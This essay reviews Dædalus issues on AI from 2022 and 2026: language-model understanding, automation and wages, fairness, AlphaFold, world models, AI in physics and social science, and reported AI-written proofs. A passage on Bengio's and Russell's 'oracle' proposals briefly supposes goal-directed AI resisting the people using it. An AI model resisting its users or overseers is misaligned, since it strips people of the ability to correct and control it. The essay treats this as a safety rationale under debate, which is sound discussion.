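AI companies have not built their leading models this way. A large language model has no explicit list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so Russell's results don't apply to it directly. He had expected the field to return within a decade from pure deep learning to systems built on logic and probability. So far it has come to rely even more on large networks. But his diagnosis does not depend on that forecast, and people have not become any better at writing down everything they want.

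### Do language models understand?

In *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, Christopher Manning (2022), a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, explains how much a network can learn by guessing words. The training process hides a word in a text, or the word that comes next, and corrects the network when it guesses wrong. Grammar, word associations and facts about the world all improve its guesses, so the network learns all three. Since 2018 most such networks have been transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer calculates how relevant every other position is and combines their information accordingly, repeating this through many layers.

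Whether language models understand language depends on what meaning is. In the dominant theory in linguistics, a word's meaning is the things in the world it refers to, and some linguists conclude that a system trained only on text learns no meanings. Manning thinks meaning consists of a word's connections to objects or to other words, and that it comes in degrees. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one knows part of the word's meaning, and someone who has only read that shehnai players sit at the entrance to a house before a wedding knows a different part. By this standard, language models certainly learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones.

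In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Agüera y Arcas (2022) holds that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He supports this with his conversations with LaMDA, Google's chatbot. When he told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he dropped a violin on the bowling ball instead, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. He notes that no web page described these two breakages, so LaMDA was not just repeating one. In another story, Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and Bob secretly moves them under a cushion. LaMDA answered that Alice would look in the drawer, so it had kept track of a belief that was no longer true.

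A few selected conversations are weak evidence, and Agüera y Arcas admits in an endnote that LaMDA sometimes produced nonsense. He also calls its stated fondness for Crete "bullshit", which its trainers had encouraged by rewarding specific answers. His argument about experience is stronger. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote vividly about colours she knew only through language and her other senses. If her knowledge of pink counts as real, it is hard to say why knowledge that comes from words can never count as real.

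Yejin Choi, then at the University of Washington, was much less impressed by language models. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, calls the old commonsense problem "far from solved". She discusses a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel, one behind the other. People see an angry monster chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. They would change their minds if they learned the monsters were practising a dance. Choi argues that formal logic handles such guesses badly, because somebody has to supply its concepts and rules in advance and everyday life has far too many. She proposes writing common sense down in ordinary language instead.

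Choi's colleagues collected 1.3 million everyday facts and rules in a database called ATOMIC and used it to train a language model, COMET. ATOMIC was rather like Lenat's Cyc, but it was written in plain English, and COMET could fill its gaps. Given a sentence about Gary stacking kindling and dropping matches, which ATOMIC didn't contain, COMET inferred that he wanted to start a fire. A related model, Delphi, was trained on 1.7 million human judgements about right and wrong. People who checked its answers about everyday situations agreed with 80 to 92% of them, compared with 52.3% for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had no such training. Choi concluded that size alone does not give a model human values.

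Later models acquired common sense without a special textbook like ATOMIC. But Choi was right about values, and developers still use human judgements to train models to behave well. Manning expected models to keep lacking a human-level ability for "careful logical or causal reasoning", but by 2025 they were reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Agüera y Arcas saw the gap more clearly. He wrote that the models of 2022 simply output their first response, and that extended reasoning would take inner dialogue and revision. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem at length before they answer.

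Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what "understanding" means. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, called the argument heated, and Keyon Vafa, an AI researcher, said in the Harvard Gazette article *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there was "definitely no consensus". The philosopher Cheryl Chen said in the same article that people who say "It's raining" have felt rain on their skin, and that real understanding requires being part of the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Tests can measure understanding if it means using a concept correctly in new situations, and models have passed many that they used to fail, but if it requires physical experience, such as having felt rain, no answer a model gives could show that it understands.

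### Imitating workers or assisting them

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that trying to match human abilities is the wrong goal for AI. He distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker already does, from augmentation, in which it lets the worker do something new. Both raise output, but workers lose bargaining power when machines can replace them, whereas they can demand a share of the gains when machines make them more productive. As wealth concentrates, political power does too, and people who have lost both may be unable to regain them. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

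He also argues that imitation creates less value. If the mythical craftsman Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but no modern medicine. Most of the gains since then have come from new goods and new kinds of work, and about 60% of people now have occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson blames three groups for the bias towards automation. Researchers like to copy human skills because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to replace a worker than to redesign a business. Lawmakers tax wages more than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He would tax wages and capital more evenly, pay for training and replace the Turing test with benchmarks for what people and machines can do together. He admits that most technologies both automate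 and augment work, so officials can't simply subsidise the kind that augments workers.

Laura Tyson and John Zysman (2022) were more pessimistic. In *Automation, AI & Work*, they called AI "routine-biased technological change on steroids". Earlier machines had mainly replaced people in routine tasks, but they expected AI to take over more and more non-routine mental work. It would create demand for people in new tasks, but it would also continue or even worsen the harm automation had already done, including stagnant wages and the polarisation of employment, in which jobs in the middle of the pay scale disappear. Brynjolfsson would not deny this history, but he put more weight on the choices that could lead to a different outcome.

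Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which Brynjolfsson takes as a sign that machines have mostly made workers more valuable. But over the past forty years the average real wage of Americans with only a high school education has fallen, and he thinks changes in the use of technology are the biggest reason. Manyika reports that most recent studies project that technology will create more jobs than it destroys, and that the worst problems will be with wages and with moving people between occupations. He adds that AI could break this pattern, because it is changing faster than workers can adapt and is taking over mental and creative tasks as well as routine ones.

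Brynjolfsson also studied 950 occupations with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock. They found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations, but there were none in which it could do them all. The study dates from 2018, before language models could write programs or reports, so it can't be used to determine how much of a job today's systems could do. A test of Brynjolfsson's remedy would have to measure whether companies that augment their workers treat them better, which can't be determined from average wages.

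### Justice, law and security

Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences, but the philosopher John Tasioulas asks whether those preferences deserve to be satisfied. As Manyika summarises the objection, aligning a machine with what people want still leaves open what they ought to want. Tasioulas criticises developers and governments for assuming that the right goal is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, often measured by wealth or GDP. This assumption leaves matters that involve other values to markets.

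Iason Gabriel, of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, approaches fairness through the work of John Rawls, the American philosopher who held that a just society guarantees equal basic liberties and fair opportunities. Rawls was writing about a society's main institutions, and Gabriel extends the theory to the systems of people and technology through which those institutions increasingly work. He suggests that this could have new consequences. For example, software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan would have to leave people with a fair chance as well as predict accurately.

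The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the legal scholar Martha Minow explain why people might reasonably distrust such software. One reason is the lack of ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't fully check the program that rejected them. Another is that serving customers and making profits can conflict with privacy and the wider public good. Sonia Katyal, also a legal scholar, compares AI in policing and sentencing to a political system that leaves some people unrepresented, and expects it to lose their trust in the same way. More accurate software would not resolve either complaint if the people affected still had no say.

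Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and the law professor Aziz Huq ask what intelligent regulation would look like, given both these dangers and AI's benefits. But Manyika acknowledged to Struntz that the issue gave too little space to the rules for AI itself, especially those for developing and using it safely. He also regretted that the issue had little on countries that aren't leading in AI, or on AI's role in scientific research.

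On national security, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called on rivals to explore treaties and shared limits on AI, or to take smaller confidence-building steps if they could not agree. Carter argued that ethical rules for automated decisions would not put the United States at a disadvantage. Diane Coyle warned governments against trying to observe and optimise everything, and Helen Margetts looked for places where AI could improve public services. Michele Elam argued that technologies like AI tend to treat one idea of what it is to be human as universal, often excluding Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities.

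## The 2026 issue: AI and scientific discovery

Manyika regretted that the 2022 issue had so little on AI in scientific research, and he devoted the double issue of May 2026 to that subject. The subject's first Nobel Prizes had come in 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the physics prize for their work on neural networks, and David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the chemistry prize for designing proteins and predicting their structure. Manyika asked thirty-three scientists what the future of discovery would be in the age of AI.

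The issue has five parts. It opens with Manyika's conversations with Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist of Meta's research laboratory. The second part covers the life and physical sciences, and the third covers AI's limitations and how to make it more useful to scientists. The fourth contains essays on how AI is changing the practice of science. The last contains short personal pieces, mostly by early-career scientists.

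Manyika writes in his introduction that he is "not a bystander". He leads research teams at Google and has co-written some of the papers his contributors cite. He chose mainly people who already work where AI and science meet, and he says they do not represent the full range of scientific opinion. Their essays are good evidence of what AI can do for its most committed users and, because many openly describe failures, of where it doesn't work, but they cannot show how useful most scientists find it. Manyika's way of choosing authors tends to leave out scientists like Sarah Demers. She chairs the physics department at Yale and is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics, but has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026).

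### What AlphaFold did

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the amino acid sequence determines the shape, but for fifty years nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika 2026), Hassabis puts the number of possible shapes for an average protein at about 10³⁰⁰, far too many to search.

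DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had determined by experiment over thirty to forty years. Because it learned which shapes are plausible for a given amino acid sequence, it has to consider only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Noble (2026) recounts in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that the program's second version won an international contest for predicting protein structures. DeepMind then took about a year to predict the shapes of 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times the number in the training data. More than 3.3 million scientists have used the predictions.

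Hassabis looks for three features in a problem before trying AI on it: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. Protein folding had all three, but the data had taken biologists decades of laboratory work, and few fields have comparable data. AlphaFold does worse on proteins unlike those it learned from. AlphaFold 2 predicted the static structure of a single protein, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how molecules interact in pairs. For more than twenty years, Hassabis has wanted to simulate a whole cell, which involves long cascades of interactions among many molecules.

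### Language models or world models

Hassabis has "no doubt" that today's large general-purpose models will be the backbone of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He calls it an "open empirical question" whether making them larger will be enough. He thinks today's models lack consistency and creativity. A model that solves Olympiad problems can fail at elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question. He also thinks coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a hard problem. As a test, he proposes training a model on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

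LeCun thinks language models are the wrong foundation. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika 2026), he explains that they work because a language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for the next frame of a video, which contains countless details that the earlier frames don't determine. Scientists handle such problems by ignoring most of the detail. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, temperature and amount without reference to the positions of its molecules. LeCun wants machines to find abstractions like this themselves.

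His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains two networks together. An encoder E turns an observation x into a simpler description, E(x), and a predictor P uses it to estimate E(y), the description of what comes next. Training brings P(E(x)) closer to E(y), so the encoder learns to drop details that P cannot predict. But an encoder that gave every observation the same description would make prediction perfect and useless, so training must also preserve as much information about the observation as possible.

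Adding actions makes this a world model, which predicts how actions change an environment. If sₜ is the state of the world at time t and aₜ is an action, the model estimates the next state, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Applying f repeatedly gives the likely result of a series of actions, so a machine can compare plans before trying any. A chemist could specify a compound's properties and have the machine search for steps to produce it. If the model could estimate how reliable its predictions were, the machine could choose the experiments whose results it predicted least reliably. LeCun compares this to babies who throw toys from a high chair to check that everything falls, and are then fascinated by a helium balloon.

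Both men expect that AI will need further breakthroughs and will remain a tool for scientists for years. LeCun also accepts that some language-based systems now generate many answers and select the best, though he calls this a primitive kind of search. They disagree about whether better versions of today's models will be enough. LeCun explains more persuasively why video is hard, but he offers no scientific result from JEPA comparable to AlphaFold.

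### When experiments are the bottleneck

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026), of Google DeepMind, describes AI as a new scientific instrument that can solve problems on which whole branches of research depend. According to Manyika, Kohli expects scientists to spend less time solving puzzles and more time choosing questions.

Anima Anandkumar of Caltech is also enthusiastic about AI, but in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026) she argues that science is limited by the time and money needed to test ideas, not by a shortage of them. Suppose a laboratory can test a hundred ideas a year and one in a hundred works. A million more ideas of the same quality would still leave it with one success a year, whereas a model that raised the success rate to one in five would give it twenty. She cites a claim that AI had discovered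 2.2 million new material structures, many of which did not work as predicted when researchers tested them.

Her answer is to build physics into the models. An ordinary network usually works on a grid of fixed size, such as the pixels of an image. The neural operators that her team invented learn to turn one continuous function into another, for example the current state of the atmosphere into its state six hours later. They work at any resolution, so they can learn from a mix of coarse simulations, which take little computing power, and fine ones, which take much more. Engineers can also train them to reduce both a prediction's distance from the data and the amount by which it violates a known physical equation.

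With this method, Anandkumar's colleagues designed a catheter that reduces bacterial contamination a hundredfold, and needed only one set of physical experiments to confirm it. Their weather model, FourCastNet, is tens of thousands of times faster than traditional ones. Anandkumar is promoting her own invention, but she warns that accurate forecasts of a few hurricanes prove little, and that some AI models miss storms rarer than any in their training data. Outside the issue, Coveney and Highfield's *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (2025) also calls for combining machine learning with theory.

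In *Physics Is Different*, Smidt (2026) doubts that any one system will suit the whole of physics and says that AI will not "solve" the field. At the Large Hadron Collider, detectors register up to thirty million collisions a second, and custom electronics keep about 7,500 of them. Some of the neural networks that help to choose them take less than fifty billionths of a second. Physicists check these networks against real collisions and store a random sample of those the system would have discarded. At LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, networks trained on millions of simulated signals detect real ones within seconds. In both places, researchers built the tools for one instrument and added checks. These systems are better evidence than a forecast because they are in daily use, although more general models may need less tailoring in future.

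### What AI could do to social science

In *Field Theory*, Nelson (2026) wants social scientists to study AI as well as use it, and to return to older theories of how technology and society shape each other. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) is more worried about using it, although Crockett's own laboratory analyses social media with machine learning. Crockett warns that researchers may treat a language model's answers as objective when they reflect the views of its engineers and the people who wrote its training data. Researchers may also mistake the questions a tool can handle for all the questions worth asking. A company can also change its model without notice, making earlier studies impossible to repeat. Crockett recommends open models built for particular tasks and continued support for qualitative research.

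Manyika reports some evidence for the second worry. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed more than forty million papers and found that scientists who use AI publish three times as much as others and receive five times the citations, while the range of topics narrows. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, so these differences don't prove that AI helped them. The narrowing is easier to explain, since AI works best where data are plentiful, as Hassabis's criteria imply. Crockett adds that industry money draws scientists towards questions that technology companies like. Readers may reasonably keep this in mind because a Google executive edited the issue, though he published the criticism.

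### Artificial scientists, with and without goals

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors. It found more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive than the best human ones. Physicists can calculate how well each would work, but Krenn and Champion (2026) report in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that after half a year of study, the team still did not know why the designs worked.

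Krenn and Champion use a definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand something if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By this standard, nobody yet understands the detectors. Krenn and Champion suggest building a "Teacher AI" that would explain such discoveries with diagrams, examples and exercises.

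Several of their ten questions are about whether programmers can turn a good scientist's curiosity or creativity into something a computer can maximise. Surprise is a good example of the difficulty. One standard measure, −log₂ p, depends only on how improbable an observation was. Any sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin scores 20 bits, although someone who already knew the coin was fair has learned nothing about it. Bayesian surprise instead measures how much an observation x changes one's belief in each hypothesis h:

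Σ p(h|x) log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)]

This gives the coin tosses a score of zero, which is more sensible, but it does not capture the sense of beauty that many scientists feel at an unexpected result. Krenn's group has also had more than a hundred research leaders rate over four thousand AI-generated ideas, but it still cannot say what makes an idea interesting.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, does not want machines to pursue their own goals, even in science, until researchers can make those goals match what people want. As Manyika presents it, Bengio's "Scientist AI" would form theories and answer questions but not act in the world. Russell, who in 2022 proposed machines that are unsure of people's preferences, also favours such "oracles" for safety reasons.

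An oracle would be less likely to resist the people using it, but people would still have to do the experiments, and its answers could be dangerous if misused. Krenn and Champion give the example of an easily reproduced bioweapon. Bengio's proposal addresses the danger from a machine's own aims and leaves misuse to other safeguards. Neither he nor Russell wrote an essay for the issue, so their case gets only a paragraph in the introduction.

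### The proofs of autumn 2026

In his introduction, Manyika takes a modest view of AI in mathematics. He cites work by Terence Tao and colleagues, who found that current systems were good at constructing mathematical objects but struggled when they could not reach the answer by improving a score step by step. Manyika concludes that AI lacks "the capacity for deep new insights", at least for now, but this judgement was out of date about six months later.

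On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called it the year's most important result in his field so far. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n grid, both are sums of n! products. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps. The proofs confirm Leslie Valiant's conjecture that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n.

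An AI system could not have proved this just by searching for better ways to calculate the permanent, since the theorem rules out every efficient one. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, appeared the same month. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to x cannot differ from a smooth estimate by much more than √x. In his conversation with Hassabis, Manyika had given the distribution of primes as an example of mathematics that might have no structure we understand.

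These results show that AI can produce deep proofs, but not that it can pass Hassabis's harder test, because people posed both problems, Bernhard Riemann in 1859 and Valiant in the 1970s. VP ≠ VNP also leaves open the related question of P versus NP, which Hassabis called one of the most important in science.

These proofs are limited evidence of what AI can do in laboratory science, because a proof needs no experiments. Aaronson says both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. LeCun had noted that AI systems can rate their own work when the output is a proof or a computer program. A new drug or battery material still has to go through the slow tests that Anandkumar describes. Ross King says in Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* that AI alone is not yet better than human scientists, but that a human with AI is better than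 a human alone. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy chose 278 projects that will bring AI into scientific research, including one to help physicists tune a particle experiment, and their results will be a better test of AI in the laboratory than these proofs are.

### Anadol's map of words

The artist Refik Anadol mapped every word in the 1988, 2022 and 2026 issues for the issue's cover, as he describes in Dædalus' *Mapping Four Decades of AI Research* (2026). He used UMAP, a method that finds each item's nearest neighbours in a large dataset and arranges the items so that neighbours stay close together. Each word has a position in three dimensions and a colour mixed from red, green and blue. Anadol reports that "intelligence", "learning" and "human" appear in all three issues, but that their neighbours change from "neuron" in 1988 to "equity" in 2022 and "prediction" in 2026.

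He calls the map "the actual structure of collective knowledge made tangible", which is too strong. He doesn't explain in his statement how he measured similarity between words or which UMAP settings he used, and different settings can produce quite different pictures of the same data. The map also predates the Fall 2026 issue, *Artful Intelligence*, in which eight fiction writers imagine life with AI. Even a perfect map would largely reflect what the editors had asked for. Manyika commissioned essays on justice for the 2022 issue, so it is no surprise to find "equity" there.
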